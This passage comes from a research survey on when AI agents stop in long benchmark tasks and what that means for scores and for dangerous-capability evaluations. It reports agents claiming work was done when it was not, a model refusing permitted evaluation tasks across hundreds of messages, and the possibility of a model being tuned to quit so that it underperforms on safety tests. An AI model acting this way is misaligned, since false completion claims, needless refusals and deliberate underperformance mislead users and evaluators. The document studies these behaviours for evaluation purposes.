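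Liu tested this with Gemini 2.5 Flash on small synthetic tasks, such as looking up values, adding them and comparing periods. The main analysis covers 22 tasks. Each began either with all the evidence collected or with some missing that the agent could still obtain. Each agent could make at most four decisions and three further tool calls. Liu compared the evidence check with three other ways of deciding when to stop.

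| Who decides | Unsupported stops, of 66 unfinished starts | Supported answers, of all 132 runs | Finished work wrongly rejected, of 66 |
|---|---|---|---|
| An existing critic program | 47 | 84 | 0 |
| The same critic with a chance to recover | 40 | 92 | 0 |
| A language model that reads the full record | 18 | 64 | 21 |
| Evidence check | 0 | 97 | 0 |

The evidence check eliminated unsupported stops, whereas the critic with a chance to recover had allowed 40 of 66. The language model used as a judge still accepted 18 unsupported answers and rejected about a third of the finished work.

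But there were only five more supported answers, 97 instead of 92. The counts imply that 31 of the 66 unfinished runs reached a supported answer with the evidence check, compared with 26 with the recovering critic. The other 35 apparently ended with no accepted answer. Refusing the stop therefore turned most of the false claims into visible failures and only a few into successes. Anyone who relies on the answers would much prefer a visible failure, but it doesn't raise the score. The agents might have recovered more often with more than four decisions.

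The check needed few extra resources. Compared with the recovering critic, it added an average of 0.9 decision turns, 4,653 tokens, 2.3 seconds and about a quarter of a cent per run, though the number of turns almost doubled, from 1.09 to 1.99. In practice, writing the contracts would probably take the most effort. If a contract omits a requirement, the agent can omit it too, and the check can't detect a false record. Liu also notes that the faults in the fixed-case tests were the kinds the program was built to check, which favors it.

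An evidence check could suit paper replication well. The contract could list every experiment in the paper and require a result file for each, with a log showing that the agent's own code produced it. An agent could then not finish with code it had never run, which is where PaperBench's agents lost many of their points. But someone would have to prepare the list for each paper, and it would give the agent much of what it is supposed to work out for itself in PaperBench.

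The idea helps much less for tasks like AutoLab's, where the claim that most needs checking is that nothing better exists. A record of past attempts can't show that, so the harness can only weigh the claim against the cost of running the agent for another hour.

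## When a run stops or stalls, should it be continued, restarted or ended?

When an agent quits early and the remaining time is free, further work usually improves the result. In recorded runs, starting over each time the agent quit raised average scores by about four points out of 100. Restarting agents that were still working but had stopped improving lowered scores, because it discarded useful work. Ending a run makes sense when time is expensive and the run has little left to gain. The run's score is a better guide to how much it can still gain than the time it has spent stuck.

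### What stopped runs give up

Zheng and colleagues still have the best estimate of how much stopped runs would have gained by continuing. They compared each stopped run with its siblings, which are other attempts by the same model at the same task. Siblings that kept working from a score within 5 points of the stopped run's gained another 4.8 points on AutoLab (95% interval 2.2 to 7.7) and 7.2 on FrontierSWE (4.6 to 9.3).

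The siblings may have kept working because things were going well, so the researchers also tried stricter matching on AutoLab. The estimate was 4.7 points when runs had to have a similar time since their last improvement, 6.4 when they had to have a similar recent gain, and 8.4 when they had to have both (with a wide interval of 1.8 to 13.8). The estimate didn't shrink with stricter matching, which is some evidence against this bias but doesn't rule it out.

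### Testing rules on recorded runs

Both benchmarks have timestamped scores for intermediate versions of the work, so Zheng and colleagues could calculate, without running any agents, what a harness rule would have scored. They call this method replay.

Suppose a model made three attempts at a two-hour task. The agent quit run A after 40 minutes and run B after 60 minutes, but used the full two hours in run C. A replay of the rule "start again whenever the agent quits" combines all of A, then all of B, then the first 20 minutes of C, and takes the best score reached in any of those pieces. Averaging over all six orders of the three runs gives the rule's score for that model and task. The replays covered 185 model-task pairs on AutoLab and 143 on FrontierSWE.

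Replay assumes that agents would behave the same way if they had less time. In the example, the replay uses the first 20 minutes of a two-hour run, but an agent that knew it had only 20 minutes might hurry. The assumption is fairly safe for the AutoLab agents, which rarely checked the clock, but it would be less safe for newer models such as Claude Fable 5.2, which seem to pace themselves.

Replay also doesn't count the time spent on grading or setting up a new run, which makes restarts look slightly too good. But a replay ends once all the recorded runs have been used, even if time remains. This happened in 18% of the restart-on-quit replays on AutoLab and 31% on FrontierSWE, so the true gains from restarting may be somewhat larger.

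### Restarting when the agent quits

Restart-on-quit starts a fresh run with the remaining time and keeps the best result. It raised the average score by 4.4 points on AutoLab and 3.5 on FrontierSWE, compared with a single run under the same declared budget. The restarts used another 26% of the budget on AutoLab, or about half an hour of a two-hour task, and another 20% on FrontierSWE, or about four hours of a 20-hour task.

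Most of the gain came from using time the agents had left unused. The models that left the most time unused tended to gain the most. On AutoLab, GPT-5.5 gained 13.4 points and Gemini 3.1 Pro gained 7.3. On the FrontierSWE pairs with five recorded runs, raising the maximum number of attempts from three to five increased the gain only from 4.5 to 5.5 points. The second attempt alone accounted for 60–73% of the gain.

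Another option is to divide a fixed amount of agent time equally between runs in advance. Two half-length runs scored 2.5 points higher than one full run on AutoLab but 7.3 points lower on FrontierSWE. Restart-on-quit did about as well as the best equal split on AutoLab for the same agent time, and 9.6 points better on FrontierSWE. It avoids having to guess the right run length beforehand, because a productive agent can keep going.

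The harness has to keep the best attempt, however. When it returned the last attempt instead, restarting scored 7.7 points below a single run on AutoLab and 8.6 below on FrontierSWE. The last attempt often gets only the leftover time, so it may replace an hour's good work with ten minutes of setting up. Restarting still gained 4.8 and 3.6 points when Zheng and colleagues judged each attempt by its final state and kept the best, so the harness doesn't need to track every intermediate version.

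Keeping the best attempt requires a reliable score during the run. AutoLab and FrontierSWE provide one, but PaperBench shows no score until the end. A harness for paper replication would need its own judge to choose between two attempts, and bad choices by that judge could easily cancel the few points that restarting gains.

### Would it be better to make the agent continue?

Replay can't test a stop hook, because neither benchmark has data on what happens when a harness makes an agent continue after it stops. Zheng and colleagues say that comparing forced continuation with a restart would require live runs.

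About two thirds of AutoLab runs and three quarters of FrontierSWE runs ended early. On AutoLab, restarting gained roughly 6.7 points per early ending, while siblings that kept working gained 4.8. On FrontierSWE, restarting gained roughly 4.5 points and siblings that kept working gained 7.2. Taken at face value, these figures favor restarting on AutoLab and continuing on FrontierSWE. That would make some sense, since a fresh agent can rebuild a small, fast program much more quickly than it can redo ten hours of software engineering.

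But the differences are well within the uncertainty, and the two calculations use different sets of runs. The siblings had also chosen to keep working, whereas an agent sent back by a stop hook has just concluded that it is finished and may keep repeating that conclusion, as CORAL's agents did.

### Restarting when the score stalls

A harness could also intervene while the agent is still working if the score hasn't risen for a long time. Engineers often do this with neural networks, ending training once the error on test examples stops falling, but it worked badly for agents. The table gives the change in score in points.

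| Replayed rule | Compared with | AutoLab | FrontierSWE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restart when the agent quits, keep the best attempt | A single run | +4.4 | +3.5 |
| Restart when the agent quits, return the last attempt | A single run | −7.7 | −8.6 |
| Give a working run's time to a fresh run after 10% of the budget | Letting it continue | −5.8 | −5.1 |
| Restart on quits, and also after 20% of the budget without improvement | Restarting only on quits | −4.6 | −11.5 |

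Zheng and colleagues tested restarting stalled runs after waiting times of 5% to 30% of the budget. At equal agent time, no waiting time beat the best of three simple alternatives (a single run, several shorter runs, and restart-on-quit). The alternatives had an unfair advantage because they were tuned on the same data, but the direct comparisons also count against restarting stalled runs. Even when an AutoLab agent had gone 30% of its budget without improving, letting it continue beat a fresh run by 6.2 points.

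Restarting on stalls may do worse partly because it uses up the recorded runs faster and leaves more time unused at the end of the replay, but this effect appears small. On the 86 FrontierSWE pairs with five recorded runs, allowing five attempts instead of three cut the share of replays that ran out of runs from 79% to 25%, but the loss from restarting on stalls barely changed, from 10.5 points to 10.0.

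The result is compatible with the well-known finding that restarts help search algorithms when a few attempts take extremely long to succeed. That finding concerns the time until a first success, where an unsuccessful attempt is worth nothing. A stalled research agent usually has a working program, a set of measurements and some idea of what has failed, and a restart from scratch discards all of it.

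### The size of the next improvement

A run's prospects depend on how likely it is to improve and by how much. Zheng and colleagues estimated the two separately, again comparing runs of the same model on the same task at the same elapsed time.

A stall makes an improvement less likely. Each doubling of the time since the last new best result reduced the odds of another in the next step by 26% on FrontierSWE and by about 8% on AutoLab, though the AutoLab effect was barely distinguishable from zero. Stalls had no detectable effect on the size of the next improvement.

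The size of the next improvement depended on headroom, or how far the run was below the task's reference level. When a run was 10 points behind its siblings, its next improvement was 6.5 points larger on AutoLab and 8.7 points larger on FrontierSWE. The average improvements were 14.2 and 9.9 points, respectively. New best scores tended to land near the level the siblings had reached, so runs that were further behind improved more.

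At 35% of the budget, two runs of GLM-5.2 on one AutoLab task had both gone about a tenth of the budget without a new best score. One had 65 points and gained another 22.7 before it ended, while the other had 91 and gained 1.0. A rule based only on the length of the stall would treat the two runs alike, and might end the one that was about to improve by a third.

The example somewhat overstates the pattern, because a run at 91 out of 100 could gain at most 9 more points. But the pattern also held among runs that mostly had room to improve. The researchers repeated the analysis for runs that had at least 5 points but were still below the 75th percentile of other models' final scores. Among these, a run with 10 more points than its siblings gained about 1.4 or 1.5 points less over the next tenth of the budget, a difference of roughly half the average gain for such runs.

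### When stopping is the best choice

The stopping model of Zheng and colleagues turns these findings into a rule. Under this rule, a run with a lot of headroom should continue even if it has stalled, and a run with very little should stop even if it has just improved. The length of the stall can matter only when the headroom is somewhere in between.

Formally, the comparison is still between a step's expected improvement and its cost $c$. But the chance of a new best, $\pi_k(x_k)$, now depends on the step $k$ and on the time $x_k$ since the run last improved, and the average improvement, $\mu(g_k)$, depends on the headroom $g_k$. The expected net gain from one more step is

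$$D_k = \pi_k(x_k)\,\mu(g_k) - c.$$

The model assumes that $\pi_k(x)$ never rises as the run gets older or the stall gets longer, and that $\mu(g)$ never falls as headroom grows. It then defines two thresholds for headroom:

$$\underline{\gamma}_k = \sup\{g : \pi_k(0)\,\mu(g) \le c\}, \qquad \bar{\gamma}_k(x) = \sup\{g : \pi_k(x)\,\mu(g) \le c\}.$$

The lower threshold $\underline{\gamma}_k$ is the most headroom at which a step fails to pay for a run that has just improved. The upper threshold $\bar{\gamma}_k(x)$ is the same for a run that has been stalled for time $x$. It is at least as high, because a stalled run has a smaller chance of improving and needs a larger prize to make up for it. The paper's Proposition 1 says that:

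- if $g_k > \bar{\gamma}_k(x_k)$, continuing is strictly better than stopping
- if $g_k \le \underline{\gamma}_k$, stopping is optimal, however recently the run improved
- if stalls don't affect the chance of improving, the two thresholds are equal, and the best rule is to stop once headroom falls to that level

Above the upper threshold, the run should continue because taking one more step and then stopping is better than stopping now. Below the lower threshold, it should stop because neither the next step nor any later one is worth taking, since headroom never grows and the chance of improving never exceeds its value right after an improvement. Between the thresholds, the proposition doesn't determine whether to continue or stop.

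In an invented example, each step carries a 1-point penalty, and an improvement closes half the headroom on average. The chance of improving is 20% just after a new best and 10% after a long stall. The lower threshold is then 10 points of headroom, and the upper threshold is 20. The table shows three stalled runs on a task where the reference level is 95.

| Best score | Headroom | Expected net gain from one more step | Decision |
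|---|---|---|---|
| 65 | 30 | +0.5 | Continue |
| 80 | 15 | −0.25 | The proposition leaves it open |
| 91 | 4 | −0.8 | Stop |

The run at 80 would be worth continuing if it had just improved, because its next step would be worth 0.5 points. It has stalled, so its next step loses a little, but continuing could still be the better choice because an improvement would raise its chances again.

Stopping a run above the upper threshold loses at least $D_k$, and this minimum loss grows with headroom. Agents that stop because they have just delivered a piece of work make this mistake whenever they still have enough headroom. How often a stall should affect the decision depends on how highly time is valued. When time was valued so that runs used half the budget on average, taking the stall into account changed the one-step decision at about 20% of steps on AutoLab and 28% on FrontierSWE.

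The weakest assumption is probably that a run's chance of improving only falls over time, which isn't true when the agent is waiting for a long training job to finish.

### A controller that puts a price on time

Zheng and colleagues then built a controller, a program that decides when to end a run. At every 2.5% of the budget, it measures the gap between the run's best score and the 75th percentile of other models' final scores on the task. It then looks up how much other models' runs gained over the next tenth of the budget when they had a similar gap and had been running for a similar time. If the expected gain per unit of time is below a set threshold, the controller ends the run. If the agent quits before the controller ends the run, the controller starts a new one.

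The controller used half of the task budget on average and beat the best simple alternatives by 5.9 points on AutoLab and 5.4 on FrontierSWE. It scored 69.2 on AutoLab, while the alternatives scored 68.9 with three quarters of the budget. Its advantage was similar (6.3 and 5.5 points) when the researchers chose the settings on half of the tasks and tested them on the other half.

To see which information mattered, they ran the same controller with different inputs. Every version in the table also used the elapsed time.

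| What the controller reads | Gain on AutoLab | Gain on FrontierSWE |
|---|---|---|
| Headroom | 5.9 | 5.4 |
| Headroom and length of stall | 6.3 | 5.9 |
| Length of stall | 2.6 | 1.2 |
| Score, without a reference level | 2.5 | 0.9 |
| Nothing else | 0.4 | 0.0 |

When the controller already had the headroom as an input, adding the length of the stall made almost no difference. The raw score was a poor substitute for headroom, presumably because 60 points may be excellent on one task and mediocre on another.

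On AutoLab, the controller mostly helped models that work for too long. DeepSeek V4 Pro gained 14.2 points, while the scores of Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro changed by −0.1 to 1.7 points. For models that stop early, restart-on-quit produced most of the improvement. The controller's advantage also shrank to 2.1 and 1.3 points when the average time reached a full budget, because there was little time left to save.

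The controller needs other models' scores on the same task. These are easy to get on a benchmark, but a researcher with a new problem has none. Using the maximum possible score as the reference instead still gained 2.4 points on AutoLab, but only 0.6 on FrontierSWE, which could be chance. The controller would also tend to end an unusually good run just as the agent was finding something new, because an agent that has passed nearly all earlier models has no headroom when measured against their scores.

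### One long run or several short ones

A researcher could plan several short runs from the start and keep the best, rather than react when a run quits or stalls. Hu and colleagues tested this on six Infrathon tasks with GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. They gave each model one run of 12 or 24 hours, two runs of half that length and four runs of a quarter of that length, so every option used the same total number of GPU-hours.

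The tasks came in three kinds. Operator tasks speed up a single computation, module tasks improve one component, and system tasks improve a whole training or serving process. The last column comes from the main experiment's 150 full-length runs.

| Kind of task | Best of four short runs, as a share of the long run's score | Median share of budget to reach 90% of final score |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | 102.6% | 24.6% |
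| Module | 96.9% | 11.5% |
| System | 77.3% | 40.8% |

The last column helps explain why short runs did so badly on system tasks. A typical system run gets close to its final score well after the first quarter of the time, so four quarter-length runs are all likely to end too early. On the other tasks, runs usually make most of their progress in the first quarter.

The long run beat the short runs in nine of the 12 comparisons, including all four on system tasks. GPT-6 Astra did better with a long run on all six tasks, while Claude Opus 5.5 did better with short runs on both operator tasks and one module task. There were only four model-task combinations for each kind of task, so a single lucky run could have noticeably changed the results for that kind.

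Short runs can also finish sooner, which a comparison at equal GPU-hours doesn't show. A researcher with enough hardware can run four at once and have the result in a quarter of the time. In four of the comparisons, the short runs were ahead when they ended, and the long run overtook them only later. On a task about compressing a language model's memory, both models' long runs were behind the better of two 12-hour runs at hour 12 but had passed it by hour 14.

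*EdgeBench* has a similar comparison with a clearer result. Claude Opus 4.8 worked on 17 tasks, either continuously for 12 hours or in six separate two-hour attempts that each started from scratch. The continuous runs averaged 43.0 points, and the best of each task's six attempts averaged 36.1. The first average covers three runs per task, while the second covers one set of six attempts per task.

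ByteDance's researchers conclude that agents learn from experience during a run and don't merely benefit from more tries. That is probably true to some extent, but part of the gap may exist simply because two hours is too short to write a large program, whatever the agent learns.

Much of what a restart loses may be in the files rather than the conversation. The Ralph loop kept the files when it began a new session, and GPT-5.5 scored about as well with it as in one continuing session. The model and tasks were different, so this is only a hint. Still, when giving an agent a fresh start, clearing the conversation and keeping the files may work better than discarding both.

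### Ending runs that are likely to fail

Besides getting the highest score from the available time, someone who pays for every token may want to end runs that are making no progress.

In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents can recognize such runs themselves. They recorded complete runs by five models, then showed each model its own run up to a given turn. The model had to estimate how much more it would need to spend, or declare the task impossible. The tasks were solving box-pushing puzzles, answering questions that require searching for facts, fixing software bugs and managing a warehouse.

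Ending a run the first time the model answered "impossible" would have saved between 28% and 64% of the tokens spent on failed runs, depending on the model. It would also have lowered success rates by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points, because the models sometimes gave that answer in runs that later succeeded. GPT-5.2 Instant would have saved the most tokens but had the most false alarms, while Claude Opus 4.7 would have saved the fewest tokens and had the fewest false alarms.

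The models were generally too optimistic. In failed runs, they still called the task feasible more than 70% of the time after spending 60% of the budget, and their judgments changed sharply only in the last fifth. The rule could still save a lot, which is a little surprising given how late those judgments changed. One likely reason is that a single early "impossible" ends the run, even if the model would have reversed that judgment a turn later.

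These savings come from recorded runs and appear to leave out the compute needed to ask the model for an estimate at every turn. The tasks were also mostly short, and most had a clear pass or fail. A failed bug fix earns no credit, so nothing is lost by ending an attempt that would have failed. But a paper replication that can't be completed may still earn partial credit for another experiment, so an agent could have good reason to continue even when it correctly judges full success impossible.

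### Letting agents exceed the budget

*Agent in a Bottle* (Sonthalia, Puerto and colleagues, 2026) looked at runs that ended because the agent had used up its budget. The agents had to label between 2.6 and 5.6 million items, such as product listings, with 5 million tokens and ten hours. That is only one or two tokens per item, so the agent had to build a labeling method that used very few tokens, for example by training a small model or writing a program. Ten models each made two attempts at three tasks.

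Of the 60 runs, 21 hit the token limit, eight of them without delivering a complete set of answers. The researchers repeated the 21 runs with the limit still stated but no longer enforced, and some results improved substantially. Claude Opus 5's average score on detecting AI-written text rose from 0.713 to 0.929. On this task, guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. GPT 5.6 Sol's average rose from 0.500 to 0.800 on the same task, and from 0.184 to 0.386 on extracting product details.

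Even after the change, 47 of the 60 runs fell short of what the same model achieves when it answers each item directly, compared with 48 before. That standard is demanding, since labeling every item directly can cost hundreds of times as much.

The small change in the count understates what the extra tokens could do, because 39 of the 60 runs stayed the same. But the 21 repeats were new runs, not continuations. Several of the originals had gone badly wrong, so a second try would probably have improved the average even with the limit in place.

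The 39 unchanged runs had ended because the agent declared the task complete, and some of these stops were clearly premature. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite once opened a file of millions of items, saw the first 49 lines and a notice that the output was cut off, and concluded that the file had only 49 items. It labeled those and stopped with about 99% of its tokens left. Removing the limit couldn't have helped that run, but a message asking the agent to check the length of the file might have.

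## What does a benchmark score measure when agents choose when to stop?

A score at a fixed time budget depends on both how well a model works and how long it chooses to work. On AutoLab, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 gained the fewest points over the full budget but the most per hour worked. Counting early stops against an agent makes sense for someone who wants to know what it will do unattended. It makes much less sense in tests of dangerous capabilities, where a score that is too low can make a model look safer than it is.

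### Why the curve flattens

Researchers often plot a model's average score against time. The curve usually flattens, partly because improvements get harder to find and partly because some runs have ended and their scores can no longer rise.

Zheng and colleagues separate these two causes with a simple identity. Let $S(t)$ be the share of runs still working at time $t$, and $g(t)$ the average rate at which those runs are gaining points. Then

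$$\text{average rate of gain over all runs} = S(t)\,g(t).$$

If six of ten runs are still working and they gain 5 points an hour on average, the average over all ten is 3 points an hour.

The table applies this to AutoLab, comparing an early part of the budget (10% to 35%) with a late part (60% to 100%). Rates are in points per full task budget.

| | Early | Late | Early divided by late |
|---|---|---|---|
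| Rate of gain, all runs | 79.7 | 9.1 | 8.8 |
| Share of runs still working | 0.81 | 0.44 | 1.8 |
| Rate of gain, runs still working | 98.3 | 20.5 | 4.8 |

Apart from rounding, the first ratio is the product of the other two. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, which gives each cause a share of the total fall. The share due to runs ending is

$$\frac{\ln(0.81/0.44)}{\ln(79.7/9.1)} \approx 0.28.$$

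Zheng and colleagues report 27.9%, with a 95% interval from 21.7% to 35.0%. The rest comes from slower progress in the runs that kept going.

If 81% of runs had still been working in the late part, at the same 20.5 points per budget, the curve would have risen at 16.6 points per budget instead of 9.1. This assumes that the runs that stopped would have progressed as fast as those that continued, which we can't determine from the identity.

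The 28% may also be too low, because the mix of models still running changes over time. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 were the two fastest models, and more than half of their runs had ended long before the late part began. Slower models therefore made up a larger share of the runs that remained. This change, itself a result of early stopping, could account for some of the fall from 98.3 to 20.5.

The distinction matters to anyone who extrapolates from such a curve. In *EdgeBench*, ByteDance's researchers fitted average scores with the formula

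$$\text{score}(t) = \frac{M}{1 + (t_{\text{mid}}/t)^{\beta}},$$

where $M$ is the ceiling that the score approaches, $t_{\text{mid}}$ is the time at which it reaches half the ceiling, and $\beta$ sets how steep the rise is. Averaged over 134 tasks, the curve fits all five models almost perfectly. A fit to the first 6.5 hours also predicted the scores up to hour 12 with a typical error of less than a point.

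EdgeBench's harness does not let agents stop early. If it had, the agents that stopped would have flattened the curve, and the fitted ceiling for the same models would probably have been lower.

Zheng and colleagues calculated that on EdgeBench, 31% to 43% of each model's gain between hours 2 and 12 came after hour 6. If a score rose by the same amount with every doubling of time, that share would be 39%. The GPT models had the largest late shares, at 42% and 43%, though GPT-5.5 was one of the earliest to stop on AutoLab. The two benchmarks used different tasks and harnesses, so this is only a hint, but GPT models don't seem to run out of improvements sooner than others when they have to keep working.

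### Rankings that reverse

AutoLab's models rank quite differently by gain per unit of budget than by gain per unit of working time. In the next table, the first figure is a model's gain divided by the time it was allowed, and the second is the same gain divided by the time it worked. Both are in points per full task budget.

| Model | Gain per budget allowed | Rank | Gain per budget worked | Rank |
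|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 51.9 | 1 | 64.7 | 5 |
| GLM-5.2 | 51.2 | 2 | 59.9 | 6 |
| Kimi K2.7 | 49.1 | 3 | 71.5 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 46.4 | 4 | 78.6 | 3 |
| LongCat-2.0 | 43.5 | 5 | 59.6 | 7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 41.6 | 6 | 122.8 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 32.3 | 7 | 118.6 | 2 |

These gains exclude the first 5% of the budget, so a model with a strong first version has less left to gain. The ranks may therefore not match the models' final scores.

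However, gain per hour worked is biased against persistent models, because nearly every model progresses fastest at the beginning. The average for an agent that stops after 25 minutes covers only its most productive minutes, while DeepSeek V4 Pro's average includes hours of slow progress near the end.

Zheng and colleagues checked this by measuring every model between 5% and 20% of the time budget, or minutes 6 to 24 of a two-hour task. At least 77% of each model's runs were still going throughout that window. Gemini 3.1 Pro again ranked first, and GPT-5.5 ranked third. So the objection explains part of GPT-5.5's position and probably much of the gap's size, but both models were in fact fast.

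The check can't show whether the models would have kept improving quickly. A model can find every easy improvement in 24 minutes and then get stuck. Clock time also includes the wait for the provider's servers, so a high gain per hour may be partly due to a quick connection.

Restart-on-quit better estimates what agents that stop early could have done with their remaining time. With single runs, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 9.2 points higher than GPT-5.5 on AutoLab (95% interval 1.1 to 18.0). When the replay restarted runs that had quit, Claude scored 3.4 points lower than GPT-5.5 (interval 12.0 lower to 5.1 higher). The second interval includes zero, so the result doesn't show that GPT-5.5 is better, but it suggests that Claude's lead came largely from GPT-5.5's unused time.

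Restarts reversed the order of 4 of the 21 pairs of models on AutoLab, and all four pairs included GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. Restarts hardly changed the ranking of the nine models on FrontierSWE, where the rank correlation was 0.94, meaning that about one of the 36 pairs changed order. The differences in persistence between models were smaller there, relative to the differences in score. Early stopping therefore distorts a ranking mainly when models with similar scores stop at very different times.

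### The same model under another harness

The harness can change when a model tends to stop, along with much else about its performance. *SkillHorizon*, which tests models on business workflows in seven areas, including finance, logistics and document management, contains a large example. GPT-5.6 Sol came last of the five models in the main evaluation, passing 18.6% of the tasks, while Grok 4.6 came first with 71.8%.

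The researchers then ran GPT-5.6 Sol on 50 of the finance tasks in Codex, with the same limits on tool calls.

| Outcome of the 50 tasks | Standard harness | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Passed | 9 | 42 |
| Failed after the agent submitted a final answer | 38 | 8 |
| Failed after using up its tool calls | 3 | 0 |

These 50 tasks weren't unusually easy for the model, which passed about 17% of all the finance tasks with the standard harness. None of the five models passed more than 39% of them. With Codex, the model that ranked last overall did far better than any other model had in the standard harness. The other models might have improved too, but the researchers did not run them in Codex.

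Early stopping probably explains only a small part of this jump. Codex also gave the model more direct access to the business tools, managed the conversation differently and connected to the model by a different route. GPT-5.6 Sol had completed an average of 86% to 94% of the individual goals in the finance tasks, depending on task size, but a task passed only if the whole job met the requirements. So on most of these tasks, the model seems to have done nearly everything and failed at the end, rather than stopping after an hour.

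In one of the largest document tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol submitted a final answer after finishing 11 of 81 pages and using 172 of its 1,715 permitted tool calls. The harness prompted it to confirm that the whole task should end. The agent submitted again, and the run ended.

Asking for confirmation is a compromise between accepting every stop and refusing them all. It should catch an agent that ends a run by accident, but it can't prevent a deliberate stop. The prompt also allowed agents to end an unfinished task if they honestly described what remained, which may have made stopping early seem more acceptable.

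The scores of Gemini 3.8 Flash are even harder to interpret. It completed 92.3% of the goals in the smallest tasks and 21.3% in the largest. When it submitted a failing answer on the largest tasks, it had typically completed about 1% of the goals and left 96% of its tool calls unused. We can conclude from the low score that Gemini 3.8 Flash didn't do these tasks in this harness, but very little about whether it could have.

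### The case for scoring agents as they behave

SkillHorizon's harness accepts a confirmed stop, so its scores partly depend on when agents decide to stop. A good argument for this is that a customer who leaves an agent working overnight gets only whatever exists when it stops. Judging whether research is finished is also part of doing research. If one agent needs twenty reminders to complete a replication and another needs none, the second is more useful, even if both could write the same code. Scores from a harness that supplies the reminders would not show this difference.

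ByteDance's researchers make a similar argument about technical failures. Over 12 hours, a provider's service may slow down or fail, which can lower an agent's score. They think *EdgeBench* should include these effects because agents doing real work face the same failures. They don't extend the argument to early stops, though a customer would face those too. Not letting agents stop early suits their purpose, which is to measure how agents learn over many hours.

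Agents don't behave the same way on every benchmark, which is a problem for scoring them as they behave. GPT-5.5 used a fifth of its available time on AutoLab and most of it on Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench. Customers also don't usually run a model in a benchmark's harness. If they use a product with a goal mode or a stop hook, a score from a harness that accepts the first stop measures behavior they won't see. The score is a good forecast only if the harness resembles the one people will use.

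### The case for removing early stops

Others want to know what a model could do with a little help. METR (2024), a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, takes this view in its guidelines on elicitation, which means getting a model to perform as well as it can. METR wants a score to reflect what people could reach with a plausible amount of further improvement, for several reasons. Someone might steal a model and retrain it, and the users of a public model will try many prompts and tools that the evaluator did not think of. A developer might also have adjusted a model to fail the test while keeping most of the ability, and giving it a tendency to quit would be a convenient way to do that.

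METR sorts failures into three kinds and treats each differently.

| Kind of failure | Example | What the evaluator should do |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious | The agent submits an unchecked answer with plenty of its token budget left | Fix the problem and rerun, repair it and continue from that point, or count the run as a success |
| Tradeoff | The agent abandons a particular approach too easily | Fix it during the test, or try to fix it on practice tasks and let any remaining failures count |
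| Real | The agent misunderstands a difficult technical concept | Try to fix it on practice tasks, then let any remaining failures count |

METR's list of spurious failures includes several that occur in research runs, such as giving up with most of the budget left, attempting an easier version of the task, or waiting for approval from someone who isn't there. Tradeoffs are habits that help on some tasks and hurt on others, so there may be no single correction that works everywhere. METR describes its categories as reasoned guesses that it had not confirmed by experiment.

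A habit of this kind should count as spurious only if an attentive person without special expertise could notice and correct it, and if it recurs, mostly in the same direction. Stopping after 11 of 81 pages clearly qualifies, and so do the accidental endings on AutoLab.

Many other AutoLab stops are harder to classify. If an agent says that its program is as fast as the hardware allows, it may take an expert to see that another trick would double the speed. Failing to think of that trick could well be a real limitation of the agent. So even an evaluator who follows METR's guidance can't assume that an agent that stops with time left was always able to do better.

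A short script can restart an agent that stops early or tell it to continue. Anyone who wanted to misuse a model could write one, so early stopping is a poor reason to believe that the model is safe.

### Refusing the stop doesn't guarantee an effort

UK AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, from October 2025, describes tests in which agents could not end a run by giving up. The institute ran nine models ten times on each of 71 cybersecurity puzzles, for a total of 6,390 runs. In each puzzle, the agent had to break into a program or system to find a hidden piece of text, called a flag. A run ended only when the agent submitted the correct flag, filled its context window or used 2.5 million tokens. If the agent replied without calling a tool, the harness sent a message telling it to continue.

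This rule suits the puzzles well because a program can immediately check whether the flag is right. The harness doesn't have to rely on the agent's claim that it has finished, and it can save tokens by ending the run once the puzzle is solved. Paper replication has no comparable immediate check.

Even so, some models stopped trying. They said the task was impossible, asked the absent user for help, or summarised their progress and made no more tool calls. One thanked the user and said goodbye. Three models called a tool in fewer than 75% of their replies. In a sample of runs on ten unsolved puzzles, between 20% and 60% of those three models' messages said the puzzle couldn't be solved with the information given, asked for more information, or told the user what to do. The automatic replies also filled the context, which may have made later work worse.

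A fourth model refused to take part in at least 30% of its runs. It repeated versions of "I'm sorry" for about 800 messages, mostly through the tool for submitting flags. The harness kept these runs going for a long time, but AISI still couldn't tell whether the model was able to solve the puzzles, although the failure rate alone would have suggested that it wasn't.

The newest model from each of the two developers almost never gave up, so the problem may be fading. Until it is gone, evaluators have to read the transcripts to know whether agents were still trying.

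### Why the choice matters more for dangerous capabilities

A score that is too low may move a model down a few places in a ranking on AutoLab, but in a safety test it may lead a developer to release a model with too few safeguards.

Developers attach consequences to such tests. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra its first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, a system for judging dangerous capabilities. Early stopping can't have hidden that model's ability altogether, but it is a concern for models that end up just below such a level, since a few more hours of work might have put them above it.

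UK AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* calls for testing models at the upper limit of their abilities and for finding and fixing "egregious failures". It doesn't specify whether stopping early counts as such a failure, though the institute's own puzzle harness treats it as one.

As models get better at using extra time, a test probably misses more of their ability when they stop early. Earlier models often stopped making progress quickly on cybersecurity tasks, so a larger budget mostly added cost, and an agent that quit early lost little. Working with the security company Irregular, AISI found that this had begun to change around November 2025, and that recent models could make good use of token budgets 10 to 50 times larger.

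For safety tests, evaluators should refuse stops or restart the agent, and they should use more than one method because the choice can change which model scores higher. In PaperBench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat o1 when models could end the task but trailed it when they couldn't. METR recommends using whichever harness gets the best performance from each model. Under that rule, a harness that helps one model can't make another look less capable than it is.

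### What to report

Zheng and colleagues recommend that benchmarks publish each score with the share of the budget used and the gain per unit of working time. They also want benchmarks to state whether the harness accepts an agent's decision to stop, and to record every intermediate score and the reason each run ended.

Most of this takes very little effort to report because the harness already has the information. Leaving it out can limit what later researchers can analyze. FrontierSWE shows the full sequence of grades for only 47.7% of its runs, so Zheng and colleagues had to exclude the others from most of their analyses.

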